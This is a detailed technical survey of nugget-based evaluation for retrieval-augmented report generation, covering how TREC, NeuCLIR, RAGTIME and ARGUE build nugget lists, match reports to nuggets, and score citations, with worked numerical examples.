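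Leaving the selection until the end keeps the highlighted facts available if someone later wants a different list. But the list then depends heavily on one person's judgment about which high-level questions matter. If that person neglects a question, the list leaves out the facts that belong to it, even those that an assessor in every language highlighted.

### How the reader's background changes the list

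The main task had 61 requests but only 50 problem statements, because eleven statements were each used in two requests with different readers. Each pair of requests shared a pool of articles, because the assessors judged relevance to the problem statement alone. The reader's background mattered when the high-level questions were chosen.

The archaeologist who asks about Machu Picchu wants the report to guide fieldwork, so the question about quarrying is an obvious choice. For a travel agent asking about the same site, an assessor might leave it out and keep more facts about what visitors can see and what the buildings were for. Suppose each list has 16 nuggets, five of which appear on both. A report that covers those five and five others from the archaeologist's list scores 10/16, or 0.63, for the archaeologist and 5/16, or 0.31, for the travel agent. A system that ignores the readers' backgrounds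 and sends both the same report cannot do well on both lists unless they overlap heavily.

It's hard to say how much the lists overlap in practice. Lawrie and colleagues count only four assessed requests with more than one background, too few for a firm conclusion about either the lists or the systems. The shared reading may also make the lists more similar than they should be. If an assessor has only the problem statement in mind while highlighting, they may leave out a fact that only one of the two readers would want.

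Mayfield and colleagues hope that systems will now make better use of such details. TREC's search topics have long included a paragraph explaining what counts as relevant. Systems have rarely used it, but language models can read it easily. ARGUE also lets a request include what the reader already knows, so that the report can leave it out. This would shorten a nugget list, as the earlier questions about Kafka did in 2004.

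### Long narratives in the 2025 RAG track

The 2025 RAG track relied more on software. It used long requests called narratives, which the organisers found too cumbersome to have people write, so a program turned each group of related search queries into a request of a few sentences. For example, one group included "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?" In the resulting request, someone interested in the social impact of sport asks about athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports.

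Each narrative was too broad to judge as a whole, so the organisers divided it into sub-narratives. One language model proposed a list, a second refined it to at most ten items, and people checked and edited the result. The sports narrative has nine sub-narratives, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "How equipment affects sport popularity". Assessors gave a passage a 2 if it addressed one sub-narrative, a 3 if it addressed two or three, and a 4 if it addressed four or more.

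Four language models then proposed nuggets from the passages that were at least related to the narrative, and one of the four merged their proposals. NIST's assessors edited the merged list, rewording unclear nuggets, splitting complicated ones and assigning each nugget to the sub-narrative it fitted best. If a group of nuggets fitted none, they added a new sub-narrative. In 2024, editing 30 drafted nuggets took the assessors roughly an hour per query, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024).

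Upadhyay and colleagues print five of the sports nuggets, which belong to four sub-narratives, or parts of the request. The sample answer fully conveys two of the five, one about unequal pay and one about social cohesion, so its recall on them is 2/5, or 0.4. A sub-narrative counts as covered if the answer fully conveys at least one of its nuggets, so the answer covers two of the four, or 0.5. The gap can be larger with whole lists. In the fully manual evaluation, the best run covered 70 percent of the sub-narratives but conveyed only 39 percent of the vital nuggets.

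Sub-narratives could also help an assessor check a list for gaps. If the request asks about equipment but nothing on the list concerns it, something is probably missing. Sub-narratives are less useful for finding facts that the request doesn't hint at, though assessors can add their own, which helps a little.

A weakness of the procedure is that nobody needed these reports. Under ARGUE, the person who writes a request should judge what belongs on the list, but a program wrote these requests, so the assessor has to guess what an imaginary reader would want. The assessors also picked the narratives they preferred to judge, so the 22 they scored are not a random sample of the 105 that the teams answered.

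The next table compares the four procedures.

| Evaluation | Who wrote the requests | Where the nuggets came from | Requests issued | Requests scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2004, final questions | Assessors, with heavy editing by NIST staff | All systems' answers and the assessor's search notes | 65 | 64 |
| NeuCLIR 2024 | Assessors | The assessor's example report, with answers added from relevant and cited articles | 59 | 20 or 21 per language |
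| RAGTIME 2025 | Pairs of assessors | Facts that assessors took from pooled articles | 61 | 34 |
| RAG 2025 | Software, from search queries | Language models' drafts, which assessors edited | 105 | 22 |

The three recent evaluations scored far fewer requests than they issued. Li and colleagues explain why this happens with manual lists. For every request, the assessor has to learn a new subject, read the documents and distil them into clear nuggets, and little of this effort carries over to the next request.

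### Recall is relative to the list

The denominator of nugget recall is the number of facts the assessor listed, and nobody knows how many facts a complete list would have. Omissions can change which of two reports scores higher. Suppose an assessor lists 14 nuggets and overlooks two essential facts. Report A conveys six of the 14 and neither missing fact, so it scores 6/14, or 0.43. Report B conveys five of the 14 and both missing facts, so it scores 5/14, or 0.36. If the assessor adds the two facts, A falls to 6/16, or 0.38, and B rises to 7/16, or 0.44.

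Report B gets no recall for its two extra facts under any of these procedures, but the effect on the rest of its score varies. In 2003 and 2004, the extra text could lower its score, because a response's length allowance grew only with the nuggets it matched. ARGUE's precision measure ignores such sentences if their citations support them. Mayfield and colleagues' sample report mentions that *Endgame* earned $2.787 billion. The claim is correct and suitably cited but is not on the list, so it does not affect the score. Under sentence support, the measure used in NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, the same sentence would count in the report's favour.

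The number of essential facts per report that NeuCLIR's assessors flagged as missing from their lists was highest for Persian, lower for Chinese and lowest for Russian. The number of unanswerable questions per request followed the same order. This is plausibly because the lists suited the Russian collection best, as it was the largest, with almost five million articles against three million in Chinese and two million in Persian. If so, many of the omissions came from how well a list suited each collection rather than from careless assessors. However, three collections are too few to settle this, and assessors with different language skills judged them.

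The assessors also counted supported facts that were on topic but not needed, and found about two to four per report. These were deliberately left out of the lists because adding them would have made the lists longer without making the reports that mention them more useful.

These counts include only facts that at least one system reported, so they miss any essential fact that every system left out. They also count a fact once for each report that contains it. The Persian average of 1.89 could therefore mean that a request's list lacks two facts that nearly every report mentions, or that it lacks a dozen that appear in a few reports each.

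### Scoring later systems with an old list

Mayfield and colleagues want nugget lists to be reusable, like the relevance judgments from old search evaluations. Researchers already reuse NeuCLIR's lists. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses them to score a system that did not take part in the track, with 19 requests of 10 to 20 nuggets each. According to the paper, it used only this collection because no other had comparable nuggets written by hand.

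Dietz and colleagues use the same lists to compare their later system, Crucible, with BulletPoints, the best report writer in the 2024 pilot. The comparison favors BulletPoints because, for the requests they judged, the assessors read every article it cited and linked the article's facts to any matching nuggets. They had no chance to do this for Crucible's citations. The missing links are therefore unlikely to explain a win for Crucible, but a loss could mean either that it wrote a worse report or that it cited good articles nobody had judged.

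Mayfield and colleagues therefore think reuse depends more on finding every answer to the listed questions, with the articles that support it, than on finding every possible nugget. RAGTIME gives a sentence credit if it conveys a nugget and its cited article supports it, even if nobody had linked that article to the nugget beforehand. This rule removes one disadvantage for later systems, but a person or a program has to check every new citation, and the rule doesn't help with facts missing from the list.

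Search researchers estimate this kind of unfairness with a leave-one-team-out test. They remove the documents that only one team contributed to the pool, as if that team had joined after the pool was built, then score all the runs again and see whether the ranking changes. Lawrie and colleagues ran the test on NeuCLIR's collection of Chinese scientific abstracts. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.97 for a measure based on the first 20 results and 0.92 for recall over the first 1,000, so the recall ranking was less stable. They still consider the collection safe to reuse.

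They report no such test for the nugget lists, which would mean removing the nuggets that assessors found only through one team's articles and rescoring every report. News nuggets might do better than documents on this test because several articles often state the same fact, so losing one article leaves the nugget in place. For example, seven articles date *Endgame*'s success to 2019. The test would remove rare facts that only one article contains, and a new system with better search is most likely to find facts of that kind.

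Later systems can score too low, but publishing the lists can also make them score too high. NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025), the page where researchers can download the data, offers both the nuggets and the sub-narratives, with a warning not to use the sub-narratives as test data. A system that received the sub-narratives as input would have the assessors' breakdown of the subject in advance. A developer who tunes a system on the published nuggets gains a similar advantage.

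An assessor can repair an incomplete list by adding the missing facts, but every earlier report must then be checked for them. Report A's score of 0.43 on the original 14 nuggets is not comparable with a new system's score on 16. Changing the denominator to 16 is not enough, because some of the old reports may already contain the new facts.

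## Deciding whether a report contains a nugget

Once the list is ready, someone checks each report for each nugget. Under Voorhees's rule for the 2004 track, a response contains a nugget if the two match conceptually, even if their wording differs. A passage can match any number of nuggets, including none. The assessor marks each nugget at most once per response, so repeating a fact doesn't increase the count.

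### Matching by meaning

*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) shows how an assessor matched two passages against a list of 16 nuggets for the question "What is the Cassini space probe?" One system returned a sentence from a news article about the next day's launch, which gives the weight of the plutonium that would power Cassini on its seven-year journey. The assessor found two nuggets in it, "32 kilograms plutonium powered" and "seven year journey". The assessor found three in another passage, about a plan to send a smaller probe called Huygens to Saturn's largest moon, Titan. One of the three was "parachute instruments to planet's surface". Titan is a moon, but the assessor evidently knew what the entry meant and ignored the error. The assessor did not credit either passage with the nugget about exploring Saturn with its rings and moons,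 even though both mention a trip to Saturn.

Paraphrases are easy to recognize when one word replaces another, and harder when the meaning depends on the surrounding text. Mayfield and colleagues reprint an example from Nenkova and Passonneau's work on summaries, with four sentences by different people about the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. Three name the bombing and describe two Libyans as "indicted" or "accused". The other mentions two Libyan suspects and a 1991 indictment, but not the bombing. Nenkova and Passonneau counted all four as conveying that two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing, although a reader could not have known this from the last sentence alone.

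In doubtful cases, an assessor can ask whether a person who had read only the report would know the nugget. This test allows some inference, as Pradeep and colleagues expect, but excludes the assessor's own prior knowledge of the subject.

### Vaguer and more specific statements

A report that is more specific than the nugget normally matches it. If the nugget is that African rulers received consumer goods for slaves, a report that mentions luxury items conveys it. The report does not match if the specific detail is wrong, such as "12 June" for an event on 26 June.

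Vaguer statements are harder to judge. Marton and Radul (2006), in *Nuggeteer*, quote a nugget about the composer Aaron Copland, "born brooklyn ny 1900", and a response that an assessor credited with it. The response calls Copland "Brooklyn-born" but gives no year. The assessor could only answer yes or no, and another assessor could reasonably have answered no. The problem lies partly in the nugget, which combines a place and a date that the assessor could have listed separately.

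In DRAGUN, a 2025 TREC track, assessors could record that a report contained only part of an answer. Systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article, and assessors checked each report against a list of questions with short answers. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) includes an answer that describes The Verge as a technology news website, located in New York City and owned by Vox Media. An assessor can mark a report that mentions only the owner as "partial" because it has some of the key elements.

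### Hedges and contradictions

Voorhees's rule does not cover hedged statements. Suppose the nugget is that *Avatar* regained first place in 2021, and a report states that it "may have" done so. The report includes the fact, but the reader can't tell whether to rely on it. Giving full credit would also reward guessing. A report suggesting that the film may have regained first place in 2019, 2020 or 2021 would get full credit whichever year was right.

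Nuggets can themselves contain a hedge. Marton and Radul reprint a 2005 TREC nugget list about links between Colombian businessmen and paramilitary groups. In one nugget, a paramilitary commander "claimed" that support from businesses was growing. In another, the militias simply enjoy growing support from private businessmen. A report that attributes the growing support to the commander matches the first nugget but does not assert the second. A report that states the support as a fact matches the second but not the first. An assessor who ignored the difference would credit either report with both nuggets.

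Contradictions are easier to recognise, but most nugget scoring does not mark them separately. Mayfield and colleagues object that the older nugget methods treat a false statement the same as a missing one. A report that gives the wrong year for *Avatar*'s return gets the same recall as one that omits the year, although the wrong year could mislead the reader. Evaluations that also check citations can catch some of these errors.

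DRAGUN's assessors marked each listed answer as supported, partially supported, contradicted or absent. If a report both supported and contradicted an answer, they marked it as contradicted. Contradicted answers earned no credit in the main score, and the organisers also calculated a separate contradiction score for each run.

Contradictions were rare, making up only 0.8 percent (roughly 120) of the 15,428 judgments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contradictions do not meaningfully separate the existing runs. However, 86.4 percent of the judgments were "none", which means that the report did not address the answer at all. When the report did address it, about one judgment in 17 was a contradiction. A reader who relies on a single report might care about errors at that rate, even if they don't affect the ranking of systems.

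### Whole reports and single sentences

In the RAG track, the assessor or language model reads an entire answer of up to 400 words and decides how well it conveys each nugget. DRAGUN's assessors also judged whole reports. RAGTIME's assessors instead compared each sentence of a report with each nugget. Lawrie and colleagues report that 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences assessed, or 39 percent, mentioned at least one nugget. The remaining sentences would include introductions, facts that were not on the nugget list and statements too vague to match.

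For a report with 12 sentences and a list of 16 nuggets, checking every sentence against every nugget takes 192 decisions, while judging the report as a whole takes 16. Assessors can work faster than this suggests by reading each sentence once and ticking the nuggets it mentions, but the number of pairs still grows with the length of the report. RAGTIME's organisers considered human assessment of their 10,000-character reports too expensive and used software instead.

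Sentence-level matching records where each nugget occurs. Evaluations like RAGTIME need this record because they give credit for a nugget only if the sentence's citations support it. The record also makes a disputed match quicker to check, whereas with whole-report matching a second assessor has to search the text again. Assessors in the NeuCLIR track also matched nuggets sentence by sentence, but Lawrie and colleagues kept this matching separate from the judgment of citation support by not telling assessors whether a sentence had citations.

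Sentence-level matching can miss a nugget that takes two sentences to express. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* prints in full the answer about African rulers, which contains an example. One sentence describes how the rulers captured people and sold them to European traders. The next begins with "This involvement" and lists gold and guns among the benefits they received. Together, the sentences convey that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, but the first doesn't mention guns and the second doesn't mention slaves.

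When a nugget is spread across several sentences, it helps if the assessor reads the surrounding sentences before judging each one, but the assessor then has to decide which sentence gets the credit. The reverse case, a sentence that conveys several nuggets, complicates the bookkeeping but poses no theoretical problem, according to Mayfield and colleagues.

Sentence-level matching can also give credit for something that the report later denies. Suppose a report contains "Many fans believe that Endgame never held the record. They are wrong." An assessor who judged the first sentence alone might credit a nugget that the film never held it, even though the report's author rejects that claim in the next sentence. DRAGUN's rule about contradictions works only if someone reads the whole report, because the supporting and contradicting statements may be several paragraphs apart.

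Whole-report matching has the opposite weakness, because an assessor may credit a nugget by combining statements that the report never connects. The African rulers answer mentions that the rulers captured people, and elsewhere that European weapons gave them a military advantage over rivals. A generous reader might conclude that the rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, which the answer never states. An assessor searching a long text for every nugget can also overlook a fact that appears only once, in half a sentence.

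The difference between the methods also depends on how a report is divided into sentences. Mayfield and colleagues want the system that writes the report to divide it, because sentence-splitting software makes mistakes. One RAGTIME team submitted English reports that averaged more than 10,000 characters, each consisting of a single "sentence". For such a report, sentence-level matching is the same as whole-report matching.

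### Support, partial support and no support

The RAG track allows three grades for each nugget. Pradeep and colleagues define the grades as "support" when the answer fully captures the nugget, "partial support" when it captures part of it, and "no support" when it captures none of it. Strict scoring gives one point for support and nothing for the other two grades. The alternative also gives half a point for partial support.

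Pradeep and colleagues illustrate the grades with five nuggets for the request "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". A language model wrote these nuggets and graded the answer against them. The same answer scored 1/5 on a different set of five edited nuggets. The table shows each nugget beside the closest content in the answer.

| Nugget | Closest content in the answer | Grade | Strict | Half credit |
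|---|---|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | They captured people inland and sold them to European traders | Support | 1 | 1 |
| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | They captured people, with no mention of wars | No support | 0 | 0 |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | They received gold, guns and other goods | Partial support | 0 | 0.5 |
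| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Their involvement was crucial for the trade's success and expansion | Support | 1 | 1 |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | States based on slavery grew | Partial support | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **3** |

The answer's recall on these five nuggets is 2/5 (0.4) under strict scoring and 3/5 (0.6) with half credit. They are a sample from a list of 15, of which the model graded six as supported, seven as partially supported and two as not supported. Recall on the full list is therefore 6/15 (0.4) under strict scoring and 9.5/15 (0.63) with half credit.

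Some of these grades are doubtful. The model graded the nugget about firearms as only partially supported, although the answer mentions guns and describes an exchange of captives for goods that included weapons. A human assessor, grading the same answer against the edited list, marked the nearly identical nugget "African rulers received firearms for slaves" as fully supported. If the model had done the same, strict recall on the sample would be 3/5 instead of 2/5.

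The model was instead more lenient than the assessor on a nugget about rulers who transported captives to "coastal slave forts". The answer mentions transport to the coast but no forts. The model marked the nugget as supported and the assessor marked it as not supported, though partial support seems correct under the definitions. The assessor never used that grade for the 18 nuggets on the edited list, marking five as supported and 13 as not supported.

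A few of the assessor's decisions are also hard to reconcile. The answer describes the slave trade as highly profitable for African rulers. It earned credit for the nugget that they benefited from the trade, but not for the nugget that taking part increased their wealth. Assessors sometimes give identical answers different marks, so not every odd grade reflects a considered view of the rule.

The choice between strict scoring and half credit can change which report scores higher. Suppose a list has ten nuggets. Report A conveys five fully and the other five not at all, so it scores 0.5 either way. Report B conveys four fully and another four partly, so it scores below A under strict scoring (0.4) but above A with half credit (0.6).

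Half credit reflects that a report with most of a fact is more useful than one with none of it. But it gives the same score whether a partial match lacks one small detail or nearly everything. It can also reward vagueness, since a report that only partly conveys all ten nuggets would score 0.5 as well. Strict scoring would give that report zero, which is harsh if each nugget lacks only a minor detail.

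Under strict scoring, a marker who is unsure whether a nugget has partial or no support can choose either without changing the score, but choosing partial instead of full support lowers it by a whole nugget. With half credit, either choice changes the score by half a nugget. Graded judgments had caused disagreement before. According to Mayfield and colleagues, Harman and Over found that assessors at the Document Understanding Conference did not agree on how much of each clause a summary conveyed.

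The 2024 RAG track used strict scoring for its main measure, and Upadhyay and colleagues kept it in 2025 because they thought it was the best suited of the 2024 measures. In the sports example, the answer says that sports foster unity across social and political divides, while the nugget is that events such as the Olympics and World Cup foster national pride. The answer was graded as partial support, so it earned nothing under strict scoring. DRAGUN, which has answers like the three-part description of The Verge, gives half credit for partial support.

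### Word overlap in POURPRE and Nuggeteer

Software for matching nuggets is older than today's language models. In the early 2000s, a team that wanted human judgments of a new system usually had to wait for the next TREC. In 2005, Lin and Demner-Fushman published POURPRE, which replaces the assessor's decision with a count of the words shared by the nugget and the system's answer.

POURPRE scores a nugget against each passage in a response by dividing the number of words they share by the number of words in the nugget, and keeps the highest score. If a nugget has four words and the best passage contains three of them, the match is worth 3/4, even if another passage contains the fourth. This prevents words scattered across the response from adding up to a match. Recall is the sum of these scores divided by the number of nuggets that count towards recall.

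On the Cassini passage, the nugget "seven year journey" scores 3/3 because all three words appear. "32 kilograms plutonium powered" scores 2/4 because the passage has "kilogram" and "power" instead of "kilograms" and "powered". Reducing words to their stems would raise this to 4/4, but Lin and Demner-Fushman found that stemming did not consistently improve the rankings. Giving more weight to rare words, so that "Huygens" would count for more than "year", did not consistently improve them either.

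POURPRE's rankings were close to the official ones, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 for the 2003 runs and 0.83 for 2004. Among the 54 runs from 2003, it reversed the order of 81 of the 1,431 pairs, and never when the official scores differed by more than 0.061. One likely reason for the agreement is that most systems at the time copied their answers from news articles. The assessors had seen those answers when they wrote the nuggets, so the wording often overlapped.

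Like ROUGE, POURPRE can credit a false statement that shares the right words and miss a correct paraphrase. One of the TREC nuggets about the physicist Enrico Fermi is "Called the atomic Bomb an evil thing". The sentence "Fermi never called the atomic bomb an evil thing" contains all seven words and would get a perfect score. Assessors also wrote their lists quickly, and another Fermi nugget contains the misspellings "belived" and "partical's". A person can easily read these words, but a correctly spelled answer would not match them.

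Nuggeteer, which Marton and Radul published a year later, makes a yes-or-no decision about each nugget, as an assessor does. Developers could therefore see which nuggets a change to their system had gained or lost, which was difficult with POURPRE's fractional scores. Nuggeteer adds up the words and short word sequences that the response shares with the nugget, giving more weight to rare words and less to sequences that also occur with the question's other nuggets. If the total exceeds a threshold, it counts the nugget as present. If an assessor has already judged an identical response, it reuses that judgment.

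Nuggeteer's decisions still depended on wording. Marton and Radul tried to improve them by also comparing new responses with ones that assessors had already credited. One credited response was the sentence that calls Copland "Brooklyn-born". A new response contained the same sentence but broke off just before those words. It had none of the words in the nugget "born brooklyn ny 1900", but Nuggeteer credited it with that nugget because it shared so many other words with the credited response. The assessors had not marked which part of the credited response expressed the nugget, so the software could not identify the words that mattered.

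Marton and Radul also warn that approximate scoring tends to undervalue new results, because a correct answer may share few words with the existing nugget descriptions. This is a greater problem for reports by language models, which rephrase their sources much more freely than the systems of 2005 did.

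## Citations and the test of correct reporting

Under ARGUE, Mayfield and colleagues credit a report with a nugget only if the sentence that conveys it also cites a document that supports the nugget. A missing or mistaken citation therefore lowers recall.

### Why a true statement can earn no credit

Language models can write accurate sentences from memory, but they can also invent things, and a reader can't tell the difference without following a citation. Mayfield and colleagues therefore use "hallucination" for false statements and also for true ones that no document in the collection supports. Requiring this support also makes comparisons between systems fairer, because a model that had memorised an encyclopedia article on Machu Picchu could otherwise score well without finding anything in the collection.

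In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang studied commercial search engines that write their own answers. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues report in *UNH @ Rag4Reports* that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences in those answers, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support the claim they accompanied. Those products are now old, but these results are why evaluators began to check citations.

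TREC's 2024 RAG track assessed citations separately from nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues restrict their nugget score to recall and leave citations out of it, so matching a nugget to an answer requires only the answer's text. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes how citations were scored. A citation gets 1 point if the cited passage fully supports the sentence, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Dividing the total by the number of citations gives "weighted precision", and dividing it by the number of sentences gives "weighted recall", which doesn't involve nuggets.

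For example, an answer might have one sentence that its citation fully supports, one that its citation partly supports, one that its citation doesn't support, and one with no citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5/3, or 0.5, and its weighted recall is 1.5/4, or 0.38. The assessors judged only the first passage each sentence cited, so the two figures are equal when every sentence has a citation. Upadhyay and colleagues kept support as a separate score in 2025, with half credit for partial support.

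In the RAG track, a system that writes from memory and attaches random citations could convey every vital nugget and get a nugget recall of 1.0, with a support score near zero. Under ARGUE, its nugget recall would be near zero. The RAG track's separate scores make it easier to see what went wrong, but someone who looks only at the nugget ranking would think the system was excellent.

### From sentence to document to nugget

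ARGUE connects reports to nuggets through the cited documents. The assessor links each listed answer to the documents that contain it, and the writing system never sees the list of answers. To score a sentence, the assessor follows its citation to a document, looks up the nuggets linked to that document, and checks whether the sentence answers any of their questions.

The same sentence can therefore be right with one citation and wrong with another. For the date when *Avengers: Endgame* became the highest-grossing film, the assessor linked the answer "2019" to seven articles but "July 2019" to only three of them. A sentence that gives July 2019 earns the nugget if it cites one of those three. If it cites article 8, which the assessor linked only to the year, the month has no support. A sentence that gives only the year could cite article 8 and earn the nugget.

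Mayfield and colleagues consider a citation valid if the cited document supports the sentence and the sentence responds to the request. A document supports a sentence if someone who opened it could confirm what the sentence asserts. A sentence responds to the request if it answers a nugget question and the cited document is linked to that nugget. Some evaluations may also test whether a talented author in the field would have cited that document. For instance, a travel page and an excavation report might both state that the Inca fitted their stones without mortar, but an archaeologist would probably cite the excavation report.

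Mayfield and colleagues do not require citations for introductions, background that repeats the request, or summaries of sentences that already have citations. For other sentences, the assessor can require one citation each or, to test completeness, all the valid and important ones. A citation covers only the sentence it is attached to, according to *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025), which describes software that applies the framework with a language model. Putting a single citation at the end of a paragraph, as many people do, therefore leaves the earlier sentences uncited.

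### The eight outcomes for a sentence

ARGUE uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort each sentence of a report into one of eight outcomes. The questions include whether the sentence has a citation, whether the cited document supports it and whether the claim has already appeared in the report. Depending on the outcome, the sentence raises the report's score, lowers it or is ignored. The table illustrates each outcome with an invented sentence about Machu Picchu.

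| Outcome | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The cited document does not support the sentence | "The Inca carried the stone from the coast", citing an article about ticket prices | Penalised |
| 2. The cited document supports the sentence, but the fact is not on the nugget list | "Visitors must book in advance", citing the same article | Ignored |
| 3. The sentence conveys a nugget and cites a document that supports it | "The Inca may have built on fault lines because the rock was already fractured", citing an article about the theory | Rewarded |
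| 4. The sentence has no citation and needs none | "This report reviews theories about the site's construction" | Ignored |
| 5. The sentence needs a citation but has none, and the claim is new | "The Inca fitted the stones without mortar" | Penalised |
| 6. The sentence needs a citation but has none, and the claim has appeared before | "The mortarless stonework is remarkable" | Ignored |
| 7. The sentence reports that the collection lacks some information, but the assessor did not list this gap | "The articles do not name the architect" | Penalised |
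| 8. The sentence reports a gap that the assessor listed | "No article gives the number of labourers" | Rewarded |

Only the rewarded outcomes can add to nugget recall. The penalties lower precision. The precision calculation excludes sentences with an ignored outcome, so a long introduction does not affect the score.

Outcome 2 is slow to judge because the fact is not on the list, so the assessor has to read the cited document to check it. Mayfield and colleagues expect this to be the slowest part of manual scoring.

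Outcome 7 is harsh, because the articles may really not name the architect. But the number of things a news collection lacks is practically endless, and without a penalty a system could fill its report with statements about them. The rule also makes the score depend on whether the assessor anticipated the gap. Outcome 6 is lenient. It avoids penalizing a report twice for one missing citation, but it also lets a system repeat an unsupported claim throughout the report with no further penalty.

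Walden and colleagues point out that the framework does not specify the size of rewards and penalties. In the NeuCLIR pilot, Lawrie and colleagues scored rewarded sentences 1 and penalised sentences 0, and excluded ignored sentences from both the numerator and the denominator.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Mayfield and colleagues criticised the older nugget methods for treating a false statement like a missing one, but ARGUE's recall does the same. An assessor can record whether a report answers each nugget question correctly, incorrectly or not at all, yet recall counts only the correct answers.

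Three example reports answer the film request, which has five nuggets. Report A conveys three nuggets in three properly cited sentences. Report B contains the same sentences and adds that *Avatar* regained first place in 2012, citing an article that gives the year as 2021. Report C is identical to Report B except that it gives the correct year.

| Report | What it does with the fourth nugget | Nugget recall | Sentence precision |
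|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omits it | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| B | Gets it wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| C | Gets it right | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

A has higher precision than B because the article does not support B's extra sentence (outcome 1). On recall alone, they would rank equally, although B would mislead its reader.

Precision can miss wrong answers too. Suppose the question in a nugget is an earthquake's final death toll, and the answer is 112. A report gives the toll as 40, citing an article from the first day that gives the same figure. A marker may well find the sentence supported. In that case, the sentence gets outcome 2 because 40 is not a listed answer, and neither recall nor precision falls. To catch this error, an evaluation has to count incorrect answers separately, as the DRAGUN track did with its contradiction score.

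### RAGTIME's rule and the missing judgments

The 2025 RAGTIME track applied a stricter test than ARGUE's definition of recall requires. Assessors judged each pair of a report sentence and a cited document as fully supported, partially supported or not supported. Lawrie and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it on its own. They gave no credit for partial support because the judgment does not show which part of the sentence lacks support. A nugget counts towards nugget recall, which RAGTIME calls "nugget coverage", only if the sentence that conveys it passes this test.

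The evaluation needed 25,032 of these judgments. Because of an error in sending out the work, people made only 17,071 of them. GPT-5 Mini, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the other 7,961, almost a third of the total, although Lawrie and colleagues at one point describe unjudged citations as rare.

As a check, the model judged a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. Its precision was 0.815, so people agreed with about four in five of its "supported" verdicts. Its recall was 0.814, so it recognised about four in five of the pairs that people had marked supported. If the sample was half supported and half unsupported, the model disagreed with the assessors on about 185 pairs. The organisers found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' judgments, which suggests that those are also noisy.

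To find out how much the missing judgments mattered, Lawrie and colleagues scored the runs twice more, once counting every unjudged citation as supporting its sentence (optimistic) and once counting none of them as supporting (pessimistic). A run's score with complete human judgments must lie between the two. The table gives Kendall's tau between the published ranking, which uses the model's judgments, and each of these two rankings.

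| Measure | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget coverage | 0.818 | 0.998 |
| Sentence support | 0.482 | 0.905 |

For nugget coverage, the optimistic assumption reverses the order of about one pair of runs in eleven, while the pessimistic one changes almost nothing. Sentence support is much more sensitive, and the optimistic assumption reverses about one pair in four. One plausible reason is that coverage depends only on the minority of sentences that mention a nugget.

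Lawrie and colleagues conclude from the match with the pessimistic version that the model was very strict. Its results on the sample don't quite fit this explanation, because it recognised four in five supported pairs, which is not especially strict. The unjudged citations may have included fewer good ones. The rule itself would add to the effect, since one rejected citation is enough to fail a sentence.

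The two versions bound each run's score, but a run that leads in both could still have ranked lower if people had judged the missing citations. For example, run X might have a coverage of 0.18 in the pessimistic version and 0.24 in the optimistic one, while run Y has 0.17 and 0.23. If people had found most of Y's missing citations good and most of X's bad, Y might have scored 0.22 and X 0.19. Small differences between runs in the 2025 results are therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

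### The best coverage score

Lawrie and colleagues write that the highest nugget coverage in the human judgments was 0.227, for extractive_rag, a run the organisers submitted. But their results table lists a higher score, 0.232, for las_ag_round_robin, a run from North Carolina State University's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences.

The higher figure appears to be right. The table is sorted by F1, which combines coverage with sentence support, and extractive_rag comes first on that measure, so a reader could easily mistake the coverage score in the top row for the best in the column. The version that Lawrie and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same two figures, and its chart of runs in order of coverage starts with las_ag_round_robin. The difference is tiny. With an average of 16 nuggets per request, either score means a typical report earned credit for between three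 and four of them.

In the NeuCLIR pilot a year earlier, the best human-judged recall was 0.339, for reports based on Russian news. The two results are not directly comparable because the requests, collections and nugget lists all changed.

### Is the strict rule fair?

Under RAGTIME's rule, a sentence with one good citation and one bad one earns no credit for its nugget. Other rules would score it differently. The next table shows scores for a sentence that conveys a nugget and cites two articles.

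| What the two articles support | Every citation must fully support the sentence (RAGTIME) | One full support is enough | Average of the two citations, with half credit for partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One supports the whole sentence, the other none of it | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each supports a different half | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The middle rule is the closest to how Mayfield and colleagues define recall, since they ask for "one or more" of the necessary citations.

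The best argument for RAGTIME's rule that every citation must support its sentence is that it discourages padding. If one good citation were enough, a system could attach ten loosely related articles to every sentence and get credit whenever one of them fitted. The reader would then have to open up to ten articles to check a single claim.

Judging each citation separately also suits multilingual evaluation. A sentence might cite one Arabic article and one Russian article, and an assessor who reads both languages may not be available. RAGTIME's organisers grouped the pairs of sentences and cited documents by document and sent them to people who knew the language, which works only if each citation can be judged separately. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* reports that the open-source version of ARGUE also checks one citation at a time.

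Judging each citation separately penalizes sentences that combine sources. Suppose one article reports that the Inca quarried stone on the site and another that they fitted it without mortar. A sentence that states both facts and cites both articles is accurate and easy to verify, but it fails because each article supports only half of it. NeuCLIR allowed reports to cite up to two documents per sentence, but its assessors did not combine partial judgments, which Lawrie and colleagues call a limitation. A system can avoid the problem by writing short sentences with one source each. This makes claims easier to check but discourages the synthesis that makes a report more useful than a list of facts.

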